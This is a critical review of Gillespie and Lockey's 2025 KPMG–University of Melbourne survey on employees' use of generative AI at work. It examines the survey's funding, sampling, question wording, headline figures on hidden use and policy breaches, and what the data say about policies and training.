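# Steven Lockey and Nicole Gillespie on employee use of generative AI at work

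## The authors, the survey and how it measured AI use at work

Nicole Gillespie and Steven Lockey are researchers at Melbourne Business School, part of the University of Melbourne, who study how people come to trust organisations and technologies. Gillespie, who trained as an organisational psychologist, is Professor of Management and holds the university's Chair in Trust. Lockey is a research fellow. Since 2020 their research programme has worked with KPMG, an international network of accounting and consulting firms, to survey the public about artificial intelligence. The surveys covered only Australia at first, then five countries in 2021 and 17 in 2022.

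Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues published the fourth and largest survey, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, in April 2025. They questioned 48,340 people in 47 countries and asked the 32,352 who worked an extra set of questions. Most of these workers had used AI on the job, and many of the users said they had hidden it, broken company policy or relied on output without checking it. The reliability of these admissions depends on who answered and what they took "using AI" to mean.

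### Who paid

KPMG International, KPMG Australia and the University of Melbourne funded the survey, partly through a standing research partnership attached to Gillespie's chair. According to the University of Melbourne's *Meet our new Chair of Trust, Nicole Gillespie*, her role includes leading a research programme with KPMG Australia. Lockey and Gillespie disclose in *AI ‘workslop’ is creating unnecessary extra work* that the same partnership pays for Lockey's position. Gillespie's connection to KPMG predates her role at Melbourne. The University of Queensland's *Professor Nicole Gillespie* gives her title there as KPMG Chair in Organizational Trust.

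Gillespie and colleagues state that the university team worked independently and led the design, data collection, analysis and reporting, with advice from a board of academics and industry experts. At least three of the board's 18 members hold senior posts at KPMG, including David Rowlands, its global head of AI.

KPMG sells advice on this subject. In the firm's press release for the survey, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025), Rowlands moves straight from the findings to KPMG's "Trusted AI" approach, which exists "to make trust not only tangible but measurable for clients". The study's download page, *Trust, attitudes and use of AI*, also lists KPMG's priorities for business leaders and offers help with AI strategy. KPMG (2025) attributed the year's 7.5% growth in its tax and legal business partly to client demand for AI-enabled services.

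The finding that staff misuse AI while their employers lack rules and training is convenient for the firm that helped fund the survey, but that doesn't make it wrong. Gillespie and colleagues publish the wording of the main workplace questions and the spread of answers, so anyone can redo the calculations. If the sponsor's interest influenced the report, it more likely affected the choice of headline, because the same answers can sound alarming or mild depending on the cutoff.

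### Who answered

The survey panel company Dynata supplied the respondents, 1,001 to 1,098 in each country, who completed the questionnaire online between November 2024 and mid-January 2025. The team aimed to match each national sample to official statistics on age, gender and region, to within 5%, and mostly succeeded. The main exception was people over 65, who were underrepresented in eight countries. In Slovenia, they should have made up 27% of the sample but made up 11%.

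Before launching the survey, the team ran two pilots, one with 751 people in the UK, the US and Australia and one with 793 in the US and the UK, and asked participants whether the new questions covered the ideas they were meant to measure. Professional translators put the English questionnaire into each country's main languages, and different translators translated it back, a routine way to catch shifts in meaning. The team excluded people who answered too quickly, people who failed both of the questionnaire's attention checks, and people who failed one check and also ticked the same answer throughout, typed nonsense or gave implausible combinations of answers.

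These are sound precautions against careless answers, but they don't address who joins a panel. That problem is worst in the emerging economies, where the panels held too many graduates. The authors take this category from the International Monetary Fund, and it covers 17 of the 47 countries, including India, China, Brazil and Poland. In India, 87% of respondents had a university degree, as did 82% in Egypt and 78% in Nigeria, compared with 31% in Germany, which is classed as an advanced economy.

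Gillespie and colleagues acknowledge the skew and add that online samples in such countries also tend to be younger, richer and more urban than the population. They report that the differences between countries hold up when they control statistically for age and education. This check is useful because it indicates that schooling alone does not produce the gap between India and Germany. It can't establish what share of Indian workers use AI, because graduates use AI more than other people and the Indian sample includes few non-graduates. About 130 of the thousand or so Indian respondents had no degree, and not all of those had a job.

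The survey's "global" percentages are best read as averages of 47 national samples, not as estimates for the world's workers. Each country contributed about a thousand people, so Estonia counts for roughly as much as India. Gillespie and colleagues report no weighting by population, and they appear to have applied none. In the 17 countries of the 2022 survey, a plain average of the national percentages for any use of AI at work in 2024 comes to 67%, exactly the overall figure they publish. Weighting by population would put it well above 67%, since India (96%) and China (93%) have more people than the other 15 countries combined. The choice of countries also skews the global figures, because the team favoured those at or near the top of their region on an index of government readiness for AI.

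Lockey and Gillespie use "employee" for everyone with full-time or part-time work, including people who were self-employed (16% of the group) or owned a business with staff (another 7%). A question about tools that "my employer" provides means little to someone who works for themselves, such as a freelance translator.

All the data are self-reported, including what workers say about their organisations, so the 77% who say their organisation uses AI are reporting what they have noticed or heard. Each person answered only once, so the data can show that two things go together but not which causes the other, as the authors acknowledge. With tens of thousands of respondents, even a trivial difference between groups passes a standard significance test, so the authors report a difference only if group membership also accounts for at least 3% of the variation in answers that other factors leave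 unexplained. By convention, 1% is a small effect and 6% a medium one.

### What counted as using AI

The team asked workers how often they "intentionally use AI tools, including generative AI tools", and explained that intentional use excludes AI that runs unseen inside an email filter or a search engine. Generative AI is the kind that produces text, images or other content on request, as ChatGPT does. The answers from Gillespie and colleagues break down like this:

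| Intentional use of AI at work | All 47 countries | Advanced economies | Emerging economies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 27% | 35% | 15% |
| A few times a year | 15% | 16% | 13% |
| Every few months | 15% | 14% | 16% |
| Monthly | 12% | 11% | 14% |
| Weekly | 14% | 12% | 18% |
| Daily or most days | 17% | 12% | 24% |
| "Regular" use (every few months or more often) | 58% | 49% | 72% |

The survey's headline finding is that 58% of employees regularly use AI at work. This is a generous definition of "regular", since it includes people who use AI "every few months". It excludes those who use it "a few times a year", though many people would struggle to tell the two answers apart. Each answer drew 15% of workers, so regular use would fall to 43% if the first group were excluded, or rise to 73% if the second were included. In their country charts, the authors more accurately call the 58% "semi-regular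 or regular" users. The 31% who use AI weekly or daily is a better measure of how many employees use it habitually.

The gap between the two groups of economies is wide on any of these definitions. Weekly or daily use is 42% in the emerging economies and 24% in the advanced ones. At least 80% of workers in India, China, Nigeria, the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Egypt reported regular use. In most advanced economies less than half did, though Norway, Singapore and Switzerland all passed 60%. The graduate-heavy panels probably account for some of the gap, but the authors' controls make it unlikely that they account for all of it.

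Differences between industries were about as large. Regular use ranged from 72% to 85% in information technology, media and finance, and from 43% to 47% in government, health care and transport. The team accepted whatever mix of industries the national samples contained, so these figures are rough guides.

Among people who never used AI at work, 58% said the tools were not helpful or not needed for their job, and 19% preferred to work without them. Fourteen percent said their employer had not approved or allowed AI tools, and 12% said they did not trust them.

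Among workers who used AI, 73% reported using general-purpose generative tools such as ChatGPT, Copilot or Claude. Voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa came second at 45%, followed by image, video and audio generators (31%) and narrower generative tools such as Grammarly (26%). Fewer used systems built or customised for their organisation (18%), other specialised software such as predictive analytics (18%), or robots (12%).

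Most users (70%) said they used free public tools, 42% used tools that their employer provided, and 18% paid for public tools themselves. People could choose more than one answer, and since 70 and 42 add up to more than 100, at least 12% of users must have used both free public tools and their employer's. The question also didn't link each answer to a particular tool, so somebody who writes reports with the company's Copilot licence and sets reminders with Siri could truthfully choose both. The answers show that a large majority of users used free public tools at work, whatever else they had available, but they don't quite support Gillespie and colleagues' summary that most employees use these tools "rather than" the employer's.

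Much of the discussion around the survey concerns generative AI, but most of its questions about conduct at work refer to "AI tools". The questionnaire had already given respondents a broad definition of AI, adapted from the OECD, that covers any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Its examples ranged from writing text to spotting credit card fraud and driving cars. More than a quarter of the users did not name a general-purpose chatbot among their main tools. Most workers were probably answering about ChatGPT and its rivals, since these were by far the most commonly named type of tool, but some were answering about a voice assistant or a warehouse robot, and the published results don't separate the two groups.

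### Reported benefits and the change since 2022

Workers were largely positive about what AI had done for their workplaces. Two-thirds (67%) said it had increased efficiency, 61% that it had improved access to accurate information, 59% that it had helped with ideas and innovation, and 58% that it had raised the quality or accuracy of work and decisions. On revenue the answers split almost evenly, with 46% reporting an increase and 44% no effect. (The press releases from KPMG and from the university, in Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025), both give 48% for the increase.)

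The team put these questions only to people whose organisations used AI, so the 67% amounts to about half of all the workers in the survey. An "increase" could be slight, and the team did not measure output. While 40% said AI had reduced their workload, 26% said it had increased it. On repetitive tasks, which AI is supposed to take over, slightly more workers reported spending extra time (39%) than saving it (36%).

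To measure change over time, the authors use their 2022 survey, which covered 17 countries and finished just before the release of ChatGPT. Gillespie, Curtis and colleagues describe it in *A survey of over 17,000 people*. Across those countries, the share of workers reporting any intentional use of AI at work, however rare, rose from 54% in 2022 to 67% in 2024. It rose from 37% to 66% in the United States, and by more than 20 percentage points each in Britain, Canada and Australia. The changes in Finland (56% to 57%) and Japan (49% to 51%) are too small to distinguish from no change, because each year's figure comes from a separate sample of several hundred workers.

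The share who said their organisation used AI rose faster, from 34% to 71%, but the question had changed. In 2022 people could answer yes, no or don't know. In 2024 they rated the extent of use on a scale, and the authors counted anything above "not at all" as a yes. Some of the increase may come from the new answer options, because a worker who would have answered "don't know" in 2022 could choose "to a small extent" in 2024. The authors say they also measured employees' own use "slightly differently" in the two years, but they don't give details.

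In the 2022 baseline, more than half of the workers in these countries, and 89% of those in China and India, said they were intentionally using AI at work. Few can have meant a general-purpose chatbot, because ChatGPT did not yet exist. Two years later, such chatbots were by far the most common kind of tool, so the 13-point rise in use probably understates how much the way people used AI at work had changed.

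## What employees said they had done with AI at work

Gillespie and colleagues gave workers who used AI a list of 11 kinds of conduct and asked how often each had happened "at your work". Ten were about the worker's own behaviour and one was about other people's. Workers could answer never, rarely, sometimes, often or very often, and the published chart merges the last three. The final column below adds "rarely" to them, which gives the figures that Gillespie and colleagues quote in their text.

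| Conduct, among workers who use AI | Never | Rarely | Sometimes to very often | At least rarely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uploaded company information to a public AI tool | 52% | 14% | 34% | 48% |
| Uploaded copyrighted material or intellectual property to a generative AI tool | 51% | 15% | 34% | 49% |
| Used AI in ways that break policies or guidelines | 56% | 13% | 31% | 44% |
| Used AI in ways that could be considered inappropriate | 53% | 16% | 31% | 47% |
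| Used AI without knowing whether it was allowed | 44% | 18% | 38% | 56% |
| Saw or heard of others using AI inappropriately | 37% | 20% | 43% | 63% |
| Avoided revealing the use of AI | 39% | 19% | 42% | 61% |
| Presented AI-generated content as their own | 45% | 16% | 39% | 55% |
| Relied on AI output without evaluating it | 34% | 24% | 42% | 66% |
| Put in less effort, knowing they could rely on AI | 28% | 21% | 51% | 72% |
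| Made mistakes at work because of AI | 44% | 25% | 31% | 56% |

The authors call all of this "inappropriate and complacent use". They use "complacent" to mean relying on AI without due checking or effort, as in the ninth and tenth rows.

### How the headline figures are built

The best-known figure is that 48% of employees said they had uploaded company information to a public AI tool, meaning one open to anyone, such as the free version of ChatGPT. It combines the 14% who said they did this rarely and the 34% who said sometimes, often or very often.

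The 48% who have uploaded company information are a share of employees who use AI. Gillespie and colleagues say so when they introduce the results, then mostly drop the qualifier and write only "employees". Lockey and Gillespie are more careful in their October 2025 article on "workslop", where they give the 66% who have relied on unevaluated output as a share of employees who use AI at work. This probably means everyone except the 27% who never use it, because the team asked that group a separate question about their reasons. If so, about 35% of all employees (48% of the remaining 73%) have uploaded company information, about 48% have relied on unevaluated output, and about 41% have made a mistake because of AI.

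If "rarely" doesn't count, some figures fall much more than others. The share of users who uploaded company information falls from 48% to 34%, and the share who made mistakes with AI falls from 56% to 31%. Only putting in less effort would still be admitted by a majority, at 51%. Counting "rarely" makes sense for uploads, because a single upload of customer records can do damage. It is less informative for mistakes, since most people who use any tool for long enough will eventually make one.

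The chart also has an "overall" row, which reads 44% never, 18% rarely and 38% sometimes or more. These figures match the plain averages of the 11 rows, including the row about other people. The share of users who have done at least one thing on the list is higher than this row's combined 56%, because 72% admitted to putting in less effort.

Lockey and Gillespie probably also used an average when they wrote that almost half of users have broken their organisation's policies. When asked directly, 44% said they had. Averaging that figure with the answers to the two upload questions, which Lockey and Gillespie place under the same heading, gives 47%. This average counts every upload as a breach of policy, though some employers have no policy on uploads.

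### What the questions covered

Some of the items sound worse in the text than in the chart. The chart's label for the first item is "company information", but Gillespie and colleagues add the word "sensitive" when they discuss it, and give financial, sales and customer information as examples. Someone who pasted in a customer's complaint with the name and account number should have answered yes, but so might someone who pasted in last year's published price list. The text also describes both kinds of upload as going to public tools, but the copyright question covers any generative AI tool, so uploading a journal article to a system licensed by the employer would count.

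Among workers whose organisations used AI, 35% said it had increased privacy and compliance risks, 19% said it had reduced them, and 46% saw no effect.

The wording "could be considered inappropriate" doesn't specify who would consider it so. A worker might say yes because a manager had complained, or because someone stricter could object. When workers use AI without knowing whether it is allowed (56%), the employer may be as responsible as the worker, since people can't know a rule that nobody has told them.

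The most common admission, putting in less effort because AI can do part of the work, is also the hardest to object to. Labour-saving tools are meant to reduce effort, and many employers buy AI tools hoping they will. Lockey and Gillespie class it as a quality issue. It becomes one if the worker also skips the checking, but the question didn't cover checking, and a translator who edits a machine's first draft could truthfully answer yes while producing work as good as before.

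Gillespie and colleagues didn't ask employees what mistakes they had made. They suggest that the errors mostly come from "hallucinated" content, meaning false statements that a generative tool produces in the same fluent style as true ones. That is plausible, but some users had voice assistants in mind, so the 56% who reported mistakes could include people whose assistant misheard a calendar entry as well as people who used an invented legal citation.

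### Hidden use

Lockey and Gillespie also report that 57% of employees have used AI in "non-transparent" ways. This figure is based on two answers, with 61% of employees saying they had avoided revealing that they used AI and 55% saying they had presented AI-generated content as their own.

The 57% is evidently an average of the two answers, 61% and 55%. Those rounded figures average 58%, but the missing point could come from rounding, because the team adjusted its percentages where necessary to make them add up to 100. The 57% can't be the share of users who did at least one of the two things, which must be 61% or more, or the share who did both, which is somewhere from 16% to 55%. Only the individual responses could narrow that range.

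Gillespie and Lockey give the same 61% and 55% in an article for general readers, which Startup Daily republished as *New research reveals a majority of people use AI at work* (2025). The article also says 66% had used AI without knowing whether it was allowed. The report's text and chart both give 56%, so the 66% is probably an error.

It is hard to tell from these answers how much deception was involved. "Avoided revealing" suggests intent, but the team didn't ask whom people were avoiding, and keeping quiet in front of a manager who has banned ChatGPT differs from not mentioning it to a colleague. "Presented as your own" is even vaguer, since few people add a note to a routine email to say that Copilot drafted it, and in many offices nobody would expect one. The survey has no question on whether the employer or client wanted to be told.

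Lockey and Gillespie's concern is mainly practical, since managers can't supervise AI use they don't know about, whether or not the worker meant to deceive anyone. The answers date from the winter of 2024–25, and habits may have changed since. Fortune's *Workers are lying less about AI* (2026) reports on a US survey by the software company WalkMe, in which the share of respondents who admitted passing off AI-generated work as their own fell from 48.7% in 2025 to 32.5% in 2026.

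### Checking the output and depending on it

Gillespie and colleagues also asked about good habits, which they called "critical engagement". This covers verifying AI output, weighing a tool's limitations and reflecting on whether its use is appropriate. On average across five questions, 48% of employees said they did these things most of the time or always. Verifying accuracy before using the output was the most common habit, at 56%, and thinking about the ethical implications of AI-generated content was the least common, at 42%. The other three were just under half.

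Lockey and Gillespie conclude from this that most employees do not routinely evaluate AI output. Slightly more than half said they did not routinely evaluate it critically, but a majority said they routinely verified its accuracy when asked about that separately.

Lockey and Gillespie set a much higher bar for good conduct than for bad. A worker who "sometimes" checks AI output does not count as critically engaged, but one who "rarely" skips the check counts towards the 66% who have relied on unevaluated output. If they had also counted critical engagement from "rarely" upward, the figure would have been 93% to 96% on every question, because only 4% to 7% answered "never". Those figures would not prove that employees work carefully, and the misuse figures should be read with the same caution.

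The two sets of answers are compatible, because people who usually check AI output can still occasionally rely on it without checking. If the same people answered both, at least 22% of users verify AI output most of the time or always and have also, at some point, relied on output they hadn't evaluated (66% and 56% add up to 122%).

To measure dependence on AI, the authors counted employees who answered "sometimes" or more often. They found that 43% had felt they could not complete their work without AI, 49% had relied on AI to do a task instead of learning to do it themselves, and 48% had used AI instead of collaborating with other people. Including those who answered "rarely" raises the figures to 66%, 72% and 70%. The authors say about half of employees do the last two "regularly", which is a strong word for an answer of "sometimes".

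Students who used AI reported more dependence on it than employees did. Among these students, 77% said they had felt unable to complete their work without it, even if only rarely, compared with 66% of employees.

Gillespie and colleagues take these answers as a warning that employees could lose skills over time. The concern is reasonable, but a one-off survey can't show whether skills are declining, and some of its other results count against it. Among workers whose organisations used AI, 55% said it had increased the use and development of skills, and 13% said it had reduced them. In the same group, 42% reported an increase in communication and collaboration, and 19% reported a reduction. The survey can't show whether asking a chatbot instead of a colleague saves the colleague's time for a conversation that needs a person, or means that the conversation never happens.

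Almost half of employees (48%) worried about being left behind if they didn't use AI, and Lockey and Gillespie suggest that this pressure contributes to complacent use. They cite a correlation of 0.31 between complacent use and strain at work, which means that strain accounts for about a tenth of the variation in complacent use. But strain at work is different from fear of being left behind, and having to keep fixing AI-related mistakes may cause strain.

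Lockey and Gillespie also call frequency of AI use a strong predictor of inappropriate and complacent use, with an effect of between 5% and 12% on a scale where 6% is medium. This is partly because people who use AI more often have more chances to skip a check. After accounting for frequency, they found no meaningful differences between industries in this kind of conduct.

### Australia and New Zealand

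Results in Australia, the authors' own country, were close to the global ones. In the summary of Australian results, Gillespie and colleagues report that 46% of workers had used AI inappropriately, 44% had broken policy, 51% had presented AI-generated content as their own and 59% had made mistakes. The clearest difference was in relying on output without evaluating it, which 57% of Australians had done, against 66% of workers worldwide. Gillespie and colleagues found that New Zealanders admitted to less on each of these questions, with 34% reporting inappropriate use, 34% breaking policy, 43% presenting AI content as their own, 46% making mistakes and 51% relying on unevaluated output. Each country's figures come from a few hundred AI users, so the 6-point gap between the two on unevaluated output could be chance, but the gaps of 10 points or more on inappropriate use, policy and mistakes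 probably aren't. New Zealand also ranked near the bottom of the survey for regular use of AI at work, so its workers would have had fewer opportunities to misuse it or make mistakes. On their Australian web page, Gillespie and colleagues put policy breaches at 48% instead of 44%, probably because they again averaged in the uploads.

Other countries were much further from the global figures. According to the University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI China snapshot* (2025), 87% of workers in China had presented AI-generated content as their own, 75% had used AI inappropriately and 73% had made mistakes because of it. The difference may partly reflect how much more Chinese workers use AI. Countries may also differ in how willing people are to say they presented AI-drafted text as their own, because this is only embarrassing where people think it is wrong.

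### How accurate the answers are

Gillespie and colleagues kept the survey anonymous to encourage honesty, but they still suspect that it understates the problem because of social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make one look good. If they are right, employees would have under-reported uploading customer data and over-reported checking their work, so the true share who routinely verify accuracy would be lower than the 56% who say they do.

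Some misconduct would go unreported even if every worker answered honestly. Workers can report only the mistakes they noticed, and those who rely on AI output without evaluating it are the least likely to notice them. Many of the 56% who had used AI without knowing whether it was allowed could not have said whether they had broken a policy.

More employees said they had seen or heard of others misusing AI (63%) than admitted to using it inappropriately themselves (47%). This gap is weak evidence of under-reporting, because many colleagues can know about one person's misuse, and some may have heard about it only through gossip.

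However, the questions set no time limit, so one lapse in two years of using ChatGPT is enough to move a person out of "never", which raises the share of employees who report a lapse. The team also didn't ask how serious the lapses were, so they can't tell whether a mistake reached a client, whether anyone caught it first, or what an upload contained.

If workers under-reported what they did, then even more of them have done these things than the already large number the survey found, but that would not make the typical incident more serious. How often workers did something also doesn't show how serious it was. A worker who uploaded the entire payroll once would answer "rarely", even though that is more serious than pasting meeting agendas into ChatGPT every week, which would be reported as "often".

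## Rules, training and what the authors recommend

Gillespie and colleagues blame much of this conduct on employers adopting AI faster than they wrote rules for it or taught people to use it. When the team asked workers about policies or guidance on generative AI, 34% said their organisation had a policy guiding its use, 6% said it had a ban, 41% said it had neither and 19% didn't know.

The 41% probably overstates the lag a little, because nearly a quarter of the survey's workers were self-employed or owned the business, and a plumber who works alone doesn't need a written AI policy. But a policy can't guide staff who have never heard of it, so some of the 19% are effectively without one too. Figures for organisations are similar. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a paper on finding unapproved AI tools on company computers, cites a 2025 IBM study of data breaches in which only 37% of organisations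 had policies to manage AI or detect unapproved use.

Forty-seven percent of workers had some training or education in AI. That includes university courses and what people learned in their own time, so the share trained by their employer is almost certainly lower.

Workers whose organisations used AI also rated how well those organisations managed it. In advanced economies, 55% felt there were adequate safeguards, compared with 71% in emerging economies. Fewer agreed that their organisation had policies and practices for responsible use (50% and 65%), and more agreed that it had measures to protect people's data (62% and 75%).

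Gillespie and colleagues infer that just under half of organisations in advanced economies may be using AI without adequate support and governance. This goes further than the evidence supports. The answers came from individual workers, who may not know what their employer does; a warehouse worker, for example, may not know who audits the company's software. The 45% who didn't agree that support and governance were in place also include people with no view either way. But workers may also overestimate their employer's governance. Gillespie and colleagues cite a 2024 index in which most executives believed their AI systems met responsible-AI principles, while fewer than a third had put the corresponding practices in place.

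### Why the authors think employees misuse AI

Gillespie and colleagues write that poor training, guidance and governance "may" be fuelling complacent use, and that pressure to use AI may be making it worse. Melbourne Business School puts this slightly more firmly in *Key findings on AI at work and in education*, writing that the shortage "appears to be fuelling" such use.

Lockey and Gillespie's evidence for pressure is that 48% feared being left behind and that strain correlated modestly (0.31) with complacent use. Neither finding measures pressure from an employer. The software company GoTo asked about that more directly in a survey that IT-Online reported in 2026, and 60% of employees said they felt pressured to use AI tools to boost their productivity.

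The evidence that weak guidance causes inappropriate use is shakier, because the differences between countries don't fit that explanation well. More than 70% of employees in China reported strong organisational support for responsible AI, yet three-quarters of the Chinese workers who used AI said they had used it inappropriately. Heavier use may explain some of that, so the comparison doesn't prove that support is useless, but it makes it hard to see weak support as the main cause. Fear of being left behind fits the pattern better, since 56% of employees in emerging economies reported it, compared with 42% in advanced ones.

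### What they recommend

Gillespie and colleagues first advise organisational leaders to build AI literacy by teaching staff what the tools can and can't do, and when to trust them. They say leaders should also set clear rules, monitor how people use AI and make someone accountable for it. They want this built into routines such as onboarding, project work and performance reviews. They ask managers to use AI responsibly themselves, agree norms with their teams and allow safe experiments. They advise employees to be open about their use of AI, learn its limits, follow the rules, raise concerns about misuse and check output "when important for work".

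Lockey and Gillespie also ask leaders to create psychological safety, meaning conditions in which staff can say without fear how and when they use AI. They recommend this because they are concerned about hidden use, which managers can't supervise and colleagues can't learn from. But it is hard to reconcile with their call for accountability. An employee who admits to pasting a client's accounts into ChatGPT has broken a rule, and they don't explain how a manager should reward the honesty while enforcing that rule.

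Lockey and Gillespie gave more practical advice in an October 2025 article on "workslop". Harvard Business Review had popularised the word, which means AI-generated work that looks good but does little to advance the task, so somebody else has to fix it. They cite a survey by BetterUp Labs and the Stanford Social Media Lab in which 40% of US workers had received workslop from colleagues in the past month, and each instance took almost two hours to sort out. The survey team estimated the cost at US$9 million a year for a firm of 10,000 people.

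Lockey and Gillespie cite Deloitte Australia, a competitor of KPMG, as an example of what can go wrong. That week Deloitte had apologised for a A$440,000 report to the federal government that contained multiple AI-generated errors. Such errors can therefore get past a large professional firm and reach a paying client, which the survey's question about mistakes couldn't capture. The case doesn't show whether better rules or training would have caught them.

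Lockey and Gillespie suggest three steps for employees:

- Ask whether AI is the best way to do the task, and don't use output you can't explain or defend.
- Treat the output as an editor would, checking facts, testing code and adapting it to the audience.
- When the stakes are high, tell people how you used AI and what you checked.

Lockey and Gillespie tell employers to spell out when AI is and isn't appropriate, decide where it adds most value, make clear who is responsible for what, and track the results. The advice is sensible, and most of it would be good practice with any new software. The step on responsibility is the hardest for an employee to follow because, as they acknowledge, people who use AI can lose their colleagues' trust.

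Neither set of recommendations has much about the tools themselves, although 70% of users relied on free public ones. *Generative AI Uses and Risks for Knowledge Workers in a Science Organization* (2025), a study of staff at a national laboratory, recommends that employers make their internal tools competitive with outside ones, which employees may otherwise keep using. If an employer is worried about uploads, providing a good approved chatbot might reduce them more than writing more policy would.

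### Whether policies and bans work

In the survey, AI users whose employer had rules on generative AI were more likely to report policy-breaking behaviour, such as uploading company information. The share was 67% where the employer had banned generative AI, 56% where a policy guided its use, 38% among those who didn't know whether there was a policy and 33% where there was none. Gillespie and colleagues infer that outright bans may be ineffective and that a policy alone doesn't guarantee compliance.

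The second point is reasonable, but the figures are weak evidence against bans. The team asked these questions only of people who use AI, so the figures leave out anyone who obeyed a ban by giving up AI altogether. Of the 27% of workers who never used AI, 14% said one reason was that their employer had not approved or allowed it. That is about 4% of all workers, close to the 6% who reported a ban. The two groups may not be the same people, since a tool can be unapproved without being formally banned, but the comparison suggests that prohibitions do stop some employees.

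The 33% for workers without a policy is also probably artificially low, because they have no policy to break. The four percentages probably average the answers on breaking policy and on the two kinds of upload, as the overall figure for policy breaches seems to. If so, and if none of these workers reported breaking a policy, about half of them must have made each kind of upload to bring the average up to 33%. That would nearly close the gap with the 56% under a guiding policy. In practice some will have broken other rules, such as a confidentiality agreement, so the true rate of uploads in this group probably lies between a third and a half.

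The misconduct may also have come before the rules. According to *Detecting Shadow AI*, Samsung banned generative AI tools in 2023 after discovering that employees had uploaded sensitive source code to a public chatbot. *Chat First, Worry Later* (Nirschl, Glas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Australian hospitals banned ChatGPT after medical staff had entered patient data to write clinical reports. The survey's questions set no time limit, so a Samsung engineer who uploaded code before the ban and never did it again would still count as someone who uploads under a ban. Employers whose staff use AI heavily also have more reason to write a policy, and heavy users have more opportunities to misuse AI.

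The group with a ban is also small, at 6% of the survey's workers, or about 1,900 people across 47 countries. The 67% figure is based only on those who used AI. The group is still large enough that chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap, but its members may be concentrated in particular industries or countries, and the authors don't give a breakdown by either.

Bans don't stop everyone from using AI. In *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025), a study of blind and low-vision software professionals, three participants said they used AI on their personal laptops to avoid using it on company devices. Some weighed the risk to their job against being slower without AI. A ban hurts these workers more than most, so they have a stronger reason to get round it.

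A survey by Nirschl and colleagues of 224 people in Europe who used ChatGPT at work in early 2024 had more encouraging results for policies. People whose employers had a policy used ChatGPT for a wider range of tasks and knew more about how it stores and processes data, although knowledge was low overall. The team found no sign that the type of policy affected how people used ChatGPT. Like the larger survey, this one questioned people only once, so the results may reflect better-informed employers hiring better-informed staff. It also measured what people knew about privacy, not whether they uploaded less.

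### Training and the people who have it

Gillespie and colleagues found that 63% of employees with AI training reported inappropriate or complacent use, against 46% of those without. Trained employees were also more likely to engage critically with AI most of the time or always (53% against 40%). The difference in misuse remained after the authors controlled for how often people used AI. Training accounted for about 3% of the variation in misuse and about 3% in critical engagement, which only just meets the authors' threshold for a difference worth reporting.

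The same pattern appeared among younger and richer employees. About 65% of those under 35 reported inappropriate or complacent use, compared with roughly half or fewer of older employees. Among high earners, 70% reported such use, compared with about 50% of everyone else. High earners were also more likely to report breaking policy.

Gillespie and colleagues offer three possible reasons. These groups may have formed bad habits before their employers wrote any guidelines. They trust AI more, so they may rely on it too much, and they may feel that their knowledge or seniority entitles them to decide for themselves how to use it. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* provides some support for the second reason. It describes an experiment in which people used ChatGPT, and those who knew more about AI overestimated their own performance more than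 novices did.

Another possible explanation is that training is partly a proxy for being young and well paid. Across the whole survey, 70% of people with high incomes had some AI training or education, compared with 18% of those with low incomes. The authors adjusted for frequency of use, but they don't report whether the effect of training remains after adjusting for age and income. Trained people may also be better at recognising their own misuse. For example, someone who has had data protection training knows that pasting in a customer list was wrong.

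The result also depends on what the training covered. A university course in machine learning counts as training, but it might teach nothing about what an employee may upload. The result is therefore poor evidence for or against the training in responsible use that Lockey and Gillespie recommend. They write that literacy and training go with "more critical AI engagement and fewer errors", but the survey report's section on employees doesn't give separate error figures for employees with and without training. Its overall measure of inappropriate and complacent use, which includes mistakes, is higher among employees with training.

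By contrast, *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (2026), a paper on how people learn to use generative AI at work, cites several studies that link low AI literacy with over-reliance on the tools. Both findings can be true if literacy helps people judge a particular answer but also leads them to use AI for far more of their work.

### What predicts critical engagement

The authors' main statistical support for their recommendations comes from two models, which predict how often employees use AI and how critically they engage with it. Both use data from employees whose organisations use AI. The figures below are standardised coefficients. Each is the predicted difference in the outcome, in standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers spread), when one factor is one standard deviation higher and the others stay the same.

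| Factor | Frequency of AI use | Critical engagement |
|---|---|---|
| AI literacy | 0.46 | 0.41 |
| Trust in AI at work | 0.05 | −0.24 |
| Performance benefits from AI | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| Responsible AI governance | −0.09 | 0.11 |
| Negative impacts of AI | −0.05 | 0.06 |
| AI strategy, culture and support for literacy | 0.23 | No discernible effect |

Literacy is the strongest factor in both models, and Gillespie and colleagues call it a "key lever". Among equally literate employees, those who trust AI more tend to engage with it less critically. Knowledge, confidence and training all go with greater trust, so literacy is linked to more critical engagement directly but to less through trust. Governance is also associated with more critical engagement, though less strongly than literacy, and with slightly less frequent use, which means fewer opportunities for misuse. Negative impacts show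 the same pattern more weakly.

These models predict critical engagement, not misuse. Trained employees reported more of both, so people who check AI output don't necessarily misuse AI less. Employees with higher AI literacy also tend to use AI more often, and frequent users report more misuse. Raising literacy might therefore lead staff to check output more carefully but also upload more company data.

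Some of the link between literacy and critical engagement may come from the wording of the questions. The authors measured literacy mainly by asking people to rate themselves, and one item was about being able to identify ethical issues in AI applications. Critical engagement included thinking about the ethical implications of AI-generated content. People who see themselves as careful users would tend to score well on both, however they actually use AI at work.

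Gillespie and colleagues say their data cannot support causal conclusions, so "lever" is an odd word to choose because it implies that changing one thing will change another.

### Trials of training and rules

Recent experiments on whether training changes behaviour give mixed results. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly assigned some high school seniors to read a text explaining how ChatGPT works, its limitations and how to use it properly. All the students then solved maths puzzles with suggestions from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong. They adopted 52.1% of the wrong suggestions, and reading the text did not significantly reduce this. According to the University of Warwick's summary of the study, students who had read the text became more likely to ignore correct advice. The text seems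 to have made them warier of ChatGPT's suggestions but no better at telling which were right.

*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports a more successful attempt to teach AI literacy, which improved how well students managed their use of a language model in a science task.

Training can also raise overall AI literacy without improving AI ethics, the part of literacy that matters most for misuse. In the *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) experiment, people who learned about AI by playing the part of a language model in training had higher overall AI literacy scores than a control group (55.2 against 51.4). Their AI ethics scores were almost identical (6.01 and 5.97), perhaps because both groups already rated themselves highly on ethics.

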